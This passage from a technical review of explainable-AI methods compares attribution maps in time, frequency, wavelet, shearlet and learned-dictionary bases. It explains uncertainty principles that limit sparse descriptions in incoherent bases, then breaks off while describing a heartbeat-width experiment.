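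FreqRISE's random sampling leaves a small score on every irrelevant frequency, so its maps are far from sparse. Brüsch and colleagues fixed this by setting the lowest 99.7% of scores to zero. That leaves about four of the 1,281 frequencies, which is the largest number the task can use, so the sparse result depends partly on knowing how many frequencies could matter.

### Comparing bases by deletion

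Researchers also use the Deletion test to compare maps in different bases. In the heart-rate application, Kechris and colleagues found that deleting the top 3.125% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66.4 beats per minute on average, compared with 10.1 for deleting the same share of time points.

When maps in different bases are compared, a deletion test mostly measures where the model's response is concentrated, so the frequency map's better score doesn't show that it is more accurate. For the one-cycle cosine and its linear detector, both maps are exactly right. Yet deleting the two highest-scoring time points (3.125% of the 64 coordinates) removes 1/16 of the output, while deleting the two highest-scoring Fourier atoms removes all of it. If the input is instead a single spike at n = 0 and the model outputs only that sample, deleting the two highest-scoring time points removes the whole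 output, and deleting the two highest-scoring Fourier atoms removes 1/16 of it.

Deleting random coordinates from the same basis helps separate the two effects. Removing random frequencies changed the heart-rate estimate by only 8.5 beats per minute, so the ranking of frequencies was clearly informative. Kechris and colleagues do not give a figure for random time points. Without one, the change of 10.1 beats per minute could be due to the time map ranking the points badly, or to deleting so few points having little effect even when they are ranked well.

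Deletion can also produce signals unlike anything in the training data. Setting scattered samples to zero makes a recording jagged, while removing one frequency changes it smoothly from beginning to end. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that these artifacts may differ between domains, which would prevent an accurate comparison.

The published scores do not agree on a best basis anyway. On spoken digits, Brüsch and colleagues measured how quickly the network lost confidence in the correct digit, with lower scores for a faster loss:

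| Method | Time | Frequency | Time and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.121 | 0.150 | 0.127 |
| LRP | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.134 |
| Random masking (FreqRISE and its time-domain original, RISE) | 0.207 | 0.119 | 0.076 |

All three methods explain the same network, and each favours a different basis.

Measures of concentration don't reliably determine which domain to use either, because they can disagree. *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) proposes explaining a model in several domains and automatically selecting one by a criterion such as sparsity. For one recording of an electrical device, the frequency map was more concentrated by Shannon entropy, a standard measure of spread (3.35 against 3.50, where lower is more concentrated). But the time map was sparser by the paper's own measure, which accounts for the number of coordinates (0.80 against 0.40, where higher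 is sparser). The time map had twice as many coordinates, and its many tiny scores had raised its entropy.

### When the evidence is localized in time

Some classifiers do respond to features at particular times. Cardiologists look for the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat, and a network may do the same. A frequency map would explain such a network poorly, because a brief spike is spread over many frequencies.

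*ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for these cases. It learns a small set of shapelets, finds the stretches of a recording that match them, and computes a Shapley value for each whole stretch. To remove a stretch, the method replaces it with a straight line between its endpoints, which avoids sudden jumps. The researchers compared the results with labelled stretches in four synthetic datasets and one heartbeat dataset, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every labelled point outranks every other point. ShapeX scored 0.61 to 0.81 on the synthetic data and 0.72 on the heartbeats. Integrated gradients over single time points scored 0.15 to 0.44 on the synthetic data and 0.42 on the heartbeats.

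So time-point maps can do poorly even when the evidence is localized in time. Part of the reason may be that neighbouring points are informative only together, in which case the size of the unit matters as well as the domain. But the labels in the synthetic data mark where the simulation placed a pattern, so even a perfectly accurate map would score lower if the network relied on only part of that pattern.

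In *CoLaX*, Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) add that the same pattern can mean different things in different recordings. For example, a spike in heart activity may be normal during exercise but alarming at rest. Their method weights each local pattern by a summary of the entire series. It averaged 0.89 on the four synthetic datasets, compared with 0.69 for ShapeX, but on heartbeats it was ahead on only one of three measures. Without the summary, its score on one synthetic dataset fell from 0.93 to 0.29. In such cases, a time map can mark the right stretch but omit the trend that makes that stretch important.

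### Is the time map false?

As the linear detector showed, the time map for a model that reads frequencies is calculated correctly. DFT-LRP gives another reason to trust the time scores. It derives its frequency map from only the time map and the recording, so if the time scores were wrong, the frequency scores would be too. The time map can also contain a useful clue, as it did for the network that had learned to recognize noise instead of the digit zero, where it marked the silence before and after the word.

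The marked moments matter no more to the model than the others, though readers naturally assume they do. In the hand-built classifier, shifting the input by half a cycle moves the tall peaks to where the troughs were, and the output stays the same. Over all possible shifts, every time point has a high score equally often. The map is therefore true but unhelpful, and it misleads anyone who uses it to say when the decisive event happened.

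## Why a signal concentrated in one basis is spread in another

The one-cycle cosine has one nonzero coordinate in the Fourier basis and 62 in the time basis. This is an instance of a trade-off that applies to every signal. The theorems describing it are called uncertainty principles, after Werner Heisenberg's 1927 result that a particle's position and momentum cannot both have a small variance. *A survey of uncertainty principles and some signal processing applications* (Ricaud and Torrésani, 2012) states that, in general, a vector cannot be sharply concentrated in two representations at once if the two are different enough.

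They also point out that variance is an awkward measure for periodic signals, because even the mean position on a circle is hard to define. For a finite list of numbers, counting the nonzero coordinates is easier.

### Counting coordinates in two bases

Donoho and Stark (1989), in *Uncertainty principles and signal recovery*, proved the version for time and frequency. If a nonzero signal of length N has A nonzero samples and B nonzero Fourier coefficients, then

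A · B ≥ N.

The coefficients here are those of the complex Fourier transform. A real cosine has two nonzero coefficients because it is the sum of two complex sinusoids that rotate in opposite directions. The product for the one-cycle cosine is therefore 62 × 2 = 124, which is above 64.

Elad and Bruckstein (2002), in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*, proved a version for any two orthonormal bases. It depends on their coherence μ, which is the largest absolute inner product between a vector of one basis and a vector of the other. If a nonzero vector has A nonzero coordinates in the first basis and B in the second, then

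A · B ≥ 1/μ² and A + B ≥ 2/μ.

The coherence is 1 if the bases share a vector. It is never below 1/√N, because the squared inner products of any unit-energy vector in the first basis with the N vectors of the second add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/N or more. Time and complex Fourier bases reach this minimum, since every entry of a complex sinusoid with unit energy has size 1/√N, and the general theorem gives Donoho and Stark's bound. In the real Fourier basis for 64 samples, the largest entry is √(2/64), so the bound on the product is only 32.

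The proof is short. Scale the vector to have energy 1, and let pᵢ and qⱼ be its coordinates in the bases u₁, …, u_N and v₁, …, v_N. Each qⱼ is the sum of the terms pᵢ(uᵢ·vⱼ), and no inner product is larger than μ, so

|qⱼ| ≤ μ Σᵢ|pᵢ| ≤ μ√A.

The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the squares of A numbers add up to 1, their absolute values add up to at most √A. Each qⱼ² is therefore at most μ²A. The B nonzero values of qⱼ² add up to 1, so B · μ²A ≥ 1, which is the bound on the product. The bound on the sum follows because two positive numbers add up to at least twice the square root of their product.

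A signal concentrated in a few coordinates of the first basis can put only a little energy into any one coordinate of the second, so its energy must be spread over many of them. Wigderson and Wigderson (2020), in *The uncertainty principle*, emphasize that this depends little on sinusoids. Arguments of this kind need only a limit on the size of the inner products between the two bases' vectors and a transform that preserves energy.

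### Eight evenly spaced spikes

For 64 samples and the complex Fourier basis, μ = 1/8, so the product of the two counts is at least 64 and their sum is at least 16.

| Signal of 64 samples | Nonzero samples | Nonzero complex Fourier coefficients | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spike | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| One complex sinusoid | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| Eight equal spikes, 8 samples apart | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| The same, with one spike moved by one sample | 8 | 64 | 512 |
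| The one-cycle cosine | 62 | 2 | 124 |

The eight spikes meet both bounds exactly. A sinusoid whose number of cycles is a multiple of 8 has the same value at all eight spikes, so their contributions add up. For any other whole number of cycles, the contributions cancel, which leaves only the eight frequencies 0, 8, 16, …, 56.

This cancellation is easy to destroy. In *Support of a signal and its FFT*, Cook (2021) shows that the six-sample sequence 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 has six nonzero Fourier coefficients, while a sequence of the same length with two evenly spaced ones has three. He concludes that only evenly spaced ones, shifted or multiplied by a constant, meet the bound with equality. His list omits these signals multiplied by a complex sinusoid, which also meet it because the multiplication only shifts their frequencies.

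Candès and Romberg, in *Quantitative Robust Uncertainty Principles and Optimally Sparse Decompositions*, call the tightness of the bound fragile. With the spikes in the same places, almost every choice of heights makes all the coefficients nonzero. When N is prime, evenly spaced spikes of this kind are impossible, and A + B must exceed N.

The positions of the coordinates also matter. The frequencies in the third row are evenly spaced. If a signal instead contains only eight adjacent frequencies, eight evenly spaced samples can hold only 1/8 of its energy, although based on the counts alone they could hold all of it. This limit follows from a lemma of Donoho and Stark's, which Riegler and Bölcskei (2018) reprove in *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery*.

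To study typical positions, Candès and Romberg chose the permitted samples and frequencies at random. They proved that when the two sets together contain fewer than roughly N/√(log N) coordinates, up to a constant, then with high probability any signal confined to the chosen samples has at most half its energy in the chosen frequencies, so no nonzero signal can be confined to both sets. For N = 4,096, an explicit form of their condition allows about 267 coordinates in total, while the worst-case theorem rules out such signals only when the total is below 128.

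### A random rotation

Sinusoids are a special case, so we now rotate the axes of a 4,096-dimensional space at random. The entries of the rotation matrix are the inner products between the old and new axes. Jiang (2006) proved in *How Many Entries of a Typical Orthogonal Matrix Can Be Approximated* that the entries in a limited number of columns of a random n × n rotation, when multiplied by √n, behave like independent standard normal variables. A single column, which holds the coordinates of one rotated axis, is well within that limit.

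The coherence is the largest entry of the whole matrix. It is of order √(log n/n), as Wigderson and Wigderson note. If we treat all n² entries as independent normals, the largest is about

μ ≈ 2√(log n / n) = 2√(8.32 / 4,096) ≈ 0.09.

*Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (2011) gives the same leading constant for a related quantity, the largest correlation between columns of a random matrix. With this value, 1/μ² is about 123, so Elad and Bruckstein's theorem guarantees that a rotated axis has at least that many nonzero coordinates in the original basis.

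A typical rotated axis is much more spread out. All 4,096 of its coordinates are nonzero, and the largest 1,820 or so hold 90% of its energy. Its participation ratio would be 4,096 if all the coordinates had the same size. It is actually near 1,365, a third of that, because the average fourth power of a normal variable is three times the square of its average square.

The guarantee is weak because the proof bounds every inner product by the largest one. Among the matrix's 16.8 million entries, a typical one has size 1/64, or about 0.016, and the largest is nearly six times that. Using the largest size instead of the typical one multiplies each squared coordinate by about 33, which lowers the guaranteed number of nonzero coordinates from 4,096 to about 123. To meet the guarantee exactly, an axis would need 123 coordinates of size 0.09 and 3,973 zeros, which a random rotation practically never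 produces.

Coherence can rank pairs of bases in the wrong order. The time and Fourier bases for 4,096 samples have a coherence of 1/64, much lower than the random rotation's 0.09, yet a signal of 64 equal, evenly spaced spikes has only 64 nonzero Fourier coefficients. Bandeira and colleagues proved that random unitary matrices, the complex counterpart of rotations, are very unlikely to allow a signal this sparse in both bases when the dimension n is large enough. With overwhelming probability, the numerical sparsities of every nonzero vector before and after the transformation add up to at least a fixed fraction of n.

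But their proof establishes only a tiny fraction, which they did not try to optimize. Numerical sparsity is always at least 1, so the sum is always at least 2, and their explicit bound exceeds 2 only when n is more than a million. For 4,096 dimensions, the calculation for a typical axis is more informative than either theorem.

### Signals that are nearly concentrated

Exact zeros are rare in real data, so a useful theorem must allow for small values. Bandeira and colleagues give the example of a bell-shaped signal of 211 samples that equals its own Fourier transform. All of its entries are nonzero, but only 99 are larger than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. Because 211 is prime, the theorem requires the number of nonzero entries in the signal and the number in its transform to add up to at least 212. Ignoring the tiny entries gives 99 + 99 = 198, which appears to violate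 the theorem.

Numerical sparsity avoids this problem. Bandeira and colleagues show that the product of a vector's numerical sparsities in two orthonormal bases is also at least 1/μ². Numerical sparsity is never larger than the nonzero count, so this result implies Elad and Bruckstein's. The bell-shaped signal has a numerical sparsity of about 20.5 in both bases, and the product of about 422 is twice the minimum of 211. (Time-frequency methods use similar bell-shaped windows for this reason.)

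The participation ratio has no comparable guarantee. For example, a 64-sample signal can be the sum of a unit-energy spike at n = 0 and a unit-energy constant. The Fourier transform swaps the spike and the constant, so the signal has the same coordinates in both bases. One coordinate holds 56% of the energy, and the other 63 share the rest equally. The participation ratio is 3.1 in each basis, which gives a product of only 9.8. As the number of samples grows, the ratio in each basis approaches 4. The numerical sparsity for 64 samples is 36 in each basis, because the many small entries still count toward it.

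How much of the energy a short description must include is therefore important. Riegler and Bölcskei prove a version of the theorem that makes this explicit. Suppose A coordinates in the first basis leave out at most a fraction ε of the vector's norm, and B coordinates in the second leave out at most a fraction δ. If ε + δ is less than 1, then

A · B ≥ (1 − ε − δ)² / μ².

The norm is the square root of the energy, so if a description leaves out 1% of the energy, the omitted part has 10% of the signal's norm. For 64 samples and complex Fourier coefficients, the minimum product falls from 64 to 41 if each description must include 99% of the energy, to 9 at 90%, and to zero at 75%. This loss isn't just a weakness of the proof, since a single coordinate in either basis can hold more than half the energy of the spike added to a constant.

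### What follows for an explainer

If two bases are incoherent, no vector can be described almost completely by very few coordinates in both. For example, a signal of 64 samples cannot have fewer than eight nonzero coordinates in both the sample basis and the complex Fourier basis, and a signal of 4,096 samples cannot have fewer than 64 in both. The same limit applies to the weights of a linear detector and to a feature's direction in a hidden layer.

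An analyst who chooses one basis in advance therefore also determines which features can have short descriptions. For example, a model might have one detector for a click and another for a rhythm. The click detector has a short description in time points and the rhythm detector has one in frequencies, but neither basis gives a short description of both. A dictionary that combines the two bases does, though those descriptions are unique only under additional conditions.

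Even if a model uses frequencies, some explanations over time points may be short or helpful. The argument that they must all be long and unhelpful can fail at several steps.

The theorem is about the coordinates of one vector, but a linear model's attribution combines two vectors, the input and the weights. For example, if the input is the one-cycle cosine and the model outputs only the sample at n = 0, the input is concentrated in frequency and the weights are concentrated in time. In the time basis, n = 0 gets the whole score of about 0.18 because every other weight is zero. In the real Fourier basis, the one-cycle cosine gets the whole score because every other coordinate of the input is zero.

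Both attribution maps have as few nonzero scores as possible, even though the bases are strongly incoherent. The theorem limits attribution directly when the input matches the weights, as in the cosine detector, because each score is then a squared coordinate and there are as many nonzero scores as nonzero coordinates.

The theorem also applies to the gradients of nonlinear models. Suppose a differentiable function depends on only A coordinates in one basis and only B in another. Its gradient at any input has at most A nonzero coordinates in the first basis and at most B in the second. If A · B is less than 1/μ², the gradient must be zero everywhere, so the function is constant. A differentiable model whose output changes with its input therefore cannot depend on very few coordinates in both bases.

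This argument covers only linear changes of basis. A model might, for example, respond to the amplitude of a frequency regardless of its phase. Amplitude is a nonlinear function of the input, so it has no basis vector and no coherence to calculate.

The theorem also guarantees almost nothing when the bases are close. Rotating pairs of axes by 10 degrees gives a coherence of about 0.985, so 1/μ² is only 1.03. Each new axis still has 97% of its energy in one old coordinate, so features localized in one basis remain nearly localized in the other.

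A high coherence doesn't always mean that the bases are similar. If one axis stays fixed while a random rotation mixes the other 4,095, the coherence is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing, yet almost every feature that lay along an original axis is spread out in the new basis. An analyst should examine the whole table of inner products, or measure the spread of the feature itself, before relying on the coherence.

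A signal that is spread in one basis may also be spread in another. Random noise is spread in both time and frequency. Even a cosine that completes one and a half cycles in 64 samples is nonzero at 63 time points and has 64 nonzero coordinates in the real Fourier basis, although about 79% of its energy is at one and two cycles. So a long time map is not evidence that a Fourier map would be short.

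Spreading a signal over many coordinates also makes it possible to recover missing samples, which affects masking tests. Donoho and Stark used their uncertainty principle to show when this recovery is possible. In the form that Riegler and Bölcskei give, if a signal of N samples contains only B known frequencies, M missing samples can be restored whenever M · B is less than N. The one-cycle cosine contains two complex frequencies, so any 31 of its 64 samples could be missing without any loss of information. If masking those samples lowers a model's output, the drop shows how that model handles a damaged recording, not that the masked samples held information unavailable elsewhere.

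A signal with many nonzero coordinates can still be easy to understand. The one-and-a-half-cycle cosine is nonzero in nearly every coordinate in both bases, but its frequency, amplitude and phase describe it completely. Riegler and Bölcskei extend recovery theory to signals with such compact descriptions, including points on curved surfaces and in fractal sets, by using a measure of dimension instead of a count of nonzero coordinates.

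## Windows, wavelets and dictionaries chosen for the input

A time basis suits a click and a frequency basis suits a steady rhythm, but both spread out a musical note or a heartbeat, which has a characteristic frequency as well as a beginning and an end. Other bases suit such signals better, and an explainer can also use a dictionary built for one kind of input.

### Windows and wavelets

A windowed Fourier transform, also called a short-time Fourier transform, cuts a recording into short blocks and computes the frequencies in each. In the simplest version, the blocks don't overlap. If we cut 64 samples into eight blocks and give each block its own complex Fourier basis, we get an orthonormal basis of 64 atoms, each 8 samples long.

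Longer blocks improve resolution in frequency but worsen it in time, which Bandeira and colleagues give as a practical consequence of the uncertainty principle. When a 64-sample recording is divided into blocks of L samples, an atom locates an event to within L samples, and neighbouring frequencies are 64/L cycles per recording apart. Lengthening the blocks from 8 samples to 32 reduces the frequency spacing from 8 cycles to 2, but an atom then locates an event only to within half the recording. The windows used in practice usually overlap and fade out at the ends, which gives more coefficients than samples but does not remove the trade-off.

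In a wavelet basis, this choice differs for each range of frequencies. A wavelet is a short oscillation with a mean of zero, and stretching and shifting it produces the other atoms. The simplest is the Haar wavelet, which is a positive constant on its first half and the negative of that constant on its second. The Haar basis for 64 samples has 32 wavelets of length 2, 16 of length 4, and so on up to one of length 64, plus a constant vector. The shortest wavelets locate a sudden change to within two samples, but they cover roughly all frequencies from 16 to 32 cycles. Each doubling in length halves these frequencies. Ricaud and Torrésani describe a corresponding uncertainty principle for time and scale, although the lower bound in its classical form depends on the signal.

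The table lists the number of nonzero coordinates for four signals of 64 samples. The tone is a complex sinusoid with 16 cycles, the burst is the tone's first 8 samples followed by zeros, and the step changes from 0 to 1 at n = 21.

| Signal | Time points | Fourier | Blocks of 8 | Haar wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 1 | 64 | 8 | 7 |
| Tone | 64 | 1 | 8 | 48 |
| Burst | 8 | 57 | 1 | 6 |
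| Step | 43 | 64 | 13 | 7 |

Each signal has its shortest description in a different basis. The number of atoms needed also depends on how the signal lines up with the basis. The burst needs 10 block atoms instead of 1 if it starts 4 samples later, because it then straddles two blocks, and the step needs only 2 Haar atoms instead of 7 if it occurs at n = 32.

### Selecting a basis by its cost

In 1992, Ronald Coifman and Victor Wickerhauser published a method for selecting a basis from a large library. In a simplified library, we can treat a recording of 64 samples as one block or split it into halves, and we can split each half again, down to single samples. Each block has its own Fourier basis, so the possible splits give about 210 billion orthonormal bases for the recording.

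The method scores the coefficients in each block, giving lower scores to more concentrated coefficients. Starting with the smallest blocks, it compares the combined score of each neighbouring pair with the score of the block that contains them both, and keeps the option with the lower score. It then repeats this at each higher level. After 63 comparisons, it has found the basis with the lowest total score in the library.

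This shortcut requires the quantity being minimized to be a sum over coefficients, so that the values for two blocks can be added. The nonzero count, the sum of absolute values and a form of entropy all meet this requirement. The Gini index met all of Hurley and Rickard's criteria for a measure of sparsity, but it can't be used here because it isn't a sum of this kind.

Different selection criteria can lead to different bases. Suppose the library contains only the time and Fourier bases, and a 64-sample recording equals 1 for its first 47 samples and 0 afterwards. The time basis has fewer nonzero coefficients, 47 compared with 64, but the Fourier basis has lower entropy because its constant atom holds 73% of the energy, while the time basis divides the energy equally among 47 samples.

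A bigger problem for an explainer is that the cost depends only on the recording. If a recording contains a loud hum and a faint click, the method tends to select a basis that suits the hum, even if the model responds only to the click. Selecting a new basis for every recording also brings back the problem of the basis built around x/|x|, so minimizing the total cost over a collection of recordings is safer.

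### Bases that are nearly right

A basis can contain almost the right atom and still hide a simple signal, as the Fourier basis did with the one-and-a-half-cycle cosine. A complex sinusoid that completes 10½ cycles in 64 samples also falls halfway between two atoms. In general, if a sinusoid's frequency differs from an atom's by δ cycles per recording, that atom's share of the energy is

[sin(πδ) / (N sin(πδ/N))]².

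For δ = ½, the atoms for 10 and 11 cycles each hold about 41% of the energy, or 81% together, and the rest is spread over all the others. Reaching 99% takes 32 of the 64 atoms. If a linear detector matches this sinusoid, the energy shares are also its attribution scores, so the map has two equal peaks and a long tail even though the detector responds best to a single frequency.

*Sensitivity to Basis Mismatch in Compressed Sensing* (Chi, Scharf and colleagues, 2011) examines how this problem affects compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from few measurements by assuming that it is sparse in a known basis. The frequencies in real signals rarely fall exactly on the basis's frequency grid, so the assumption usually fails to some degree.

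*Reducing Basis Mismatch in Harmonic Signal Recovery via Alternating Convex Search* (2014) describes one remedy, which is to use a finer grid of frequencies. The best atom holds at least 81% of the energy when atoms are half a cycle apart, and at least 95% when they are a quarter of a cycle apart. But a finer grid also makes neighbouring atoms more similar, so it is less certain which ones a sparse description should use. Their inner product is 0.64 at half-cycle spacing and 0.90 at quarter-cycle spacing.

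*Compressed Sensing off the Grid* (2012) avoids the grid by allowing every frequency in a continuous range. Its guarantee requires the signal's frequencies to be about four grid steps apart, although simulations suggest that one step is enough. So even a continuous dictionary can't reliably separate two frequencies that are very close together.

### Wavelet attributions for images

A pixel heatmap marks a region but does not show whether the network responded to its outline, its texture or its general shape. Wavelets help distinguish these because each has a scale as well as a position. Image wavelets also have an orientation, with separate atoms for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail.

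*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) presents the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), which inserts a wavelet transform and its inverse in front of a trained network and attributes the output to the wavelet coefficients. One version uses integrated gradients, and another averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. In a photograph of an elephant, WAM gave the trunk and ears high scores at several scales, which suggests that the network used their fine texture as well as their contours.

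Adding up the scores at each scale shows which frequency ranges a network relies on. Across 1,000 images, a standard network relied more on fine scales than three networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. Earlier studies found the same by filtering frequencies out of the images, but they needed many altered images and did not show where in an image those frequencies mattered. The totals for a single network are harder to interpret because even untrained networks give more weight to coarse scales, as Kasmi and colleagues note.

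They also compared WAM with pixel methods by deletion and by insertion, which starts from an empty input and restores the highest-scoring coordinates first. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. On photographs, WAM with integrated gradients scored 0.447 for insertion and 0.049 for deletion, while ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.113 for both. On sounds, WAM did better on insertion (0.436 against 0.267) but much worse on deletion (0.260 against 0.047). As in the heart-rate comparison, these scores partly measure how concentrated the signal is in each basis.

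The choice of wavelet affects what the map appears to show. Haar wavelets emphasize sharp edges, and the smoother Daubechies wavelets emphasize texture. But when Kasmi and colleagues switched between three types of wavelet, the insertion and deletion scores for images stayed the same to eight decimal places. They take this as evidence that the explanations don't depend on the wavelet. The exact agreement is odd, because deleting a Haar coefficient changes an image differently from deleting a coefficient of a smoother wavelet, so the switch may not have taken effect in that test.

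Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, prefer frequencies for deletion tests. They argue that setting a frequency's power to zero truly removes it, whereas a pixel has no neutral value. But setting a pixel to zero also removes one term from a sum of orthogonal vectors. And zero is no more neutral for an image's zero-frequency term, which is its average brightness, than it is for a pixel. They also found that a vision transformer, a common type of image network, needed only 4% of the Fourier components to classify 80% of images correctly. This may be due as much to the images as to the network, since photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

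### Masks on wavelets and shearlets

Another approach looks for a small part of the input that is enough to preserve the model's output. CartoonX, from Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, does this with wavelets. Let h₁, …, hₖ be an image's wavelet coefficients. CartoonX gives each one a mask value sᵢ between 0 and 1 and replaces it with

sᵢhᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)vᵢ,

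where vᵢ is random noise with the same mean and spread as the image's coefficients at that scale. It then adjusts the mask to minimize the average change in the model's output plus λ times the sum of the sᵢ. The penalty λ pushes most mask values towards zero. The explanation is the image rebuilt from the coefficients that remain.

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) justifies wavelets on the grounds that they efficiently represent smooth regions with sharp boundaries, and argues that people find such simplified images easier to interpret than scattered pixels. Both reasons concern images and readers, and the model affects only which coefficients the optimization keeps.

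The most interesting results were for misclassified images. The network labelled a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX image he appears to be holding a baby. It labelled a dog on a leopard-print chair as "Egyptian cat", and the explanation joined the dog's head to part of the chair, which formed the cat's body. These readings are plausible, but a person has to recognize the baby or the cat in a simplified picture, and removing detail may itself strengthen the resemblance.

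On 100 random images, CartoonX preserved the output better than the pixel methods when only a small share of coefficients remained. In a control comparison, keeping random wavelet coefficients was not inherently more efficient than keeping random pixels, so the advantage was not simply due to the change of basis. CartoonX is slow, taking 45 seconds to explain an image that integrated gradients explained in half a second.

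A few coarse wavelet atoms can cover a large smooth area, so CartoonX images contain blurry areas that are hard to interpret. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) removed most of this blur by adding a penalty on the total brightness of the explanation. They also replaced wavelets with shearlets, which are long, thin atoms at many orientations, and named the result ShearletX.

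Shearlets suit edges better than wavelets do because their length shrinks more slowly than their width. A shearlet that is 1/64 of an image wide is about 1/8 of the image long. Covering a straight edge across the whole image therefore takes about 8 shearlets of that width, but about 64 wavelets of the same width, because wavelets are only as long as they are wide. In one example, ShearletX separated a harp from the child playing it, while the pixel methods highlighted both. The network could evidently recognize the harp without the child.

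A mask can also create false evidence. When researchers optimize a pixel mask without requiring it to be smooth, the boundary between kept and deleted pixels can form new shapes. One such mask produced a barn that was not in the photograph. Kolek and colleagues proved that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create new edges in an idealized image with unlimited resolution. At an edge, the coefficients shrink slowly as the scale gets finer, and elsewhere they shrink very fast. Multiplying them by bounded mask values can't make them shrink more slowly, so no new edge appears. Kolek and colleagues also proved a similar result for wavelets.

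Digital images have limited resolution, so the theorem holds only approximately. On 500 images, ShearletX created a few more false edges than smooth pixel masks but far fewer than unrestricted masks. It also preserved more of the class probability than smooth pixel masks did, relative to how much of the image each kept. Such an explanation shows only that some part of the image is sufficient. Another part may be sufficient too, and the network may have used both.

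### Attribution to a chosen dictionary

Fourier, wavelet and shearlet atoms are each defined by a formula. *Data Separation by Sparse Representations* (Kutyniok, 2011) compares such fixed systems with dictionaries learned from examples. Fixed systems have fast transforms and a structure that supports proofs. Learned dictionaries fit the data very well, but their lack of structure makes them hard to analyse. An analyst can also combine systems, for instance using one for the point-like stars in an astronomical image and another for its curved filaments.

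DictXAI extends attribution to any dictionary of this kind. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*. Given an input x and atoms d₁, …, d_K, it first finds the weights αⱼ that minimize

½ |x − Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ|² + λ Σⱼ |αⱼ|.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most weights to zero. Because the reconstruction is not exact, feeding it to the model could change the output. DictXAI therefore adds a residual atom, d₀ = x − Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ, with a weight of 1. The weighted atoms then sum to exactly x, so the model's output is unchanged.

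The last step divides the output among the weights. Masking gives atom j the score f(x) − f(x − αⱼdⱼ). Integrated gradients increases all the weights together from zero to their actual values. With LRP, we divide each pixel's relevance among the atoms in proportion to what they contribute to that pixel, as DFT-LRP does with frequencies. If we include the residual's score, the scores from the last two methods add up to the output (minus the output at zero, for integrated gradients). A large residual score would suggest that the model responds to something the dictionary doesn't describe.

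For example, suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the input is (1, 1) and λ = 0.1. The minimization uses only the third atom, with a weight of about 1.31, because using the other two together would give a higher objective value. If the model outputs the first coordinate, its weights are (1, 0) and its output is 1. The third atom then gets a score of 0.93, the residual gets 0.07, and the atom (1, 0) gets 0, even though it is exactly the feature the model uses.

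DictXAI computes the sparse code without using the model, so a given input has the same code for every model, and analysts can compare different networks in the same terms. But the code may leave out atoms that a particular network responds to. CartoonX and ShearletX use the model to select coefficients, which is why they need hundreds or thousands of optimization steps for each image.

The atoms can be learned, designed or measured. For handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, Schnake and colleagues tried 800 learned atoms and about 10,000 Gabor filters, which are small striped patches with a known position, size and orientation. The Gabor dictionary had almost twice the reconstruction error despite being larger (0.032 against 0.017), but each of its atoms has an explicit meaning. For mass spectra of microbial mixtures, they used 1,104 measured spectra of 23 pure cultures as atoms,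 so each atom corresponded to a known microbe. When they compared two mixtures, the similarity between the raw spectra came from many unrelated microbes. After filtering, it came almost entirely from microbes that both mixtures contained.

### Removing a watermark from training images

In the most detailed test of DictXAI, Schnake and colleagues added a watermark to every training image of the digit 6. This gave networks a shortcut, because they could recognize a 6 without using the digit itself. They tried a horizontal stripe in a fixed place, a dotted line in varying places and a small signature in the corner. For each watermark, they trained five networks on the altered images and learned a dictionary of 400 atoms from the same images.

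They then ranked the atoms by how much of their attribution fell on the watermark, subtracted the top atoms from the training images and retrained the networks. In the test images, the watermark appeared equally often on all digits, so the shortcut no longer worked. The table gives the share of atoms whose removal gave the best accuracy, the corresponding share of pixels ranked by LRP, and the remaining gap between DictXAI and a reference model trained on clean images.

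| Watermark | Atoms removed | Pixels removed | DictXAI's gap to the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripe | 2.8% | 7.5% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% | 9.6% | 0.0 |
| Signature | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.2 |

For the signature, 1% of the dictionary is four atoms. The Fourier and wavelet methods did much worse. For the stripe and the dotted line, DFT-LRP, WAM and CartoonX did not improve on the original network, and removing their top-ranked atoms visibly distorted the digits.

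That failure doesn't mean their attributions were wrong, since the watermark was not localized in those bases. Each Fourier atom covers the entire image, so removing the atoms that form a stripe also damages the digit. The learned dictionary had an advantage because its training images contained the watermark, so it could learn atoms for the watermark alone. A dictionary learned from clean digits might have done less well.

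The ranking also used a mask marking the watermark's exact location. The researchers meant the mask to stand in for a person inspecting the atoms, and they gave it to every method. So the experiment tested how cleanly each method can remove a known artifact, not whether it can discover an unknown one. Ranking the atoms only by how much they contribute to the image inside the mask, without using the network, would show how much the attribution adds.

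The paper's main text describes the retraining as training new networks from scratch, but the supplement describes training the original five for ten more epochs. Training from scratch would show that cleaned data prevent networks from learning a shortcut, while further training would show that cleaned data can undo a shortcut they have already learned.

### Heartbeats described by their width

The electrocardiogram test used the duration of the QRS complex, a property that time points describe poorly. Schnake and colleagues trained a network to distinguish narrow complexes (at most 85 milliseconds) from wide ones (at least 105 milliseconds) in ten-second recordings. The network was 95% accurate. Their dictionary had 300,000 atoms, of which 250,000 were short waves of various widths for the QRS complex and 50,000 were smooth bumps for the rest of the heartbeat. They described each recording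 with 150 atoms, added one at a time.

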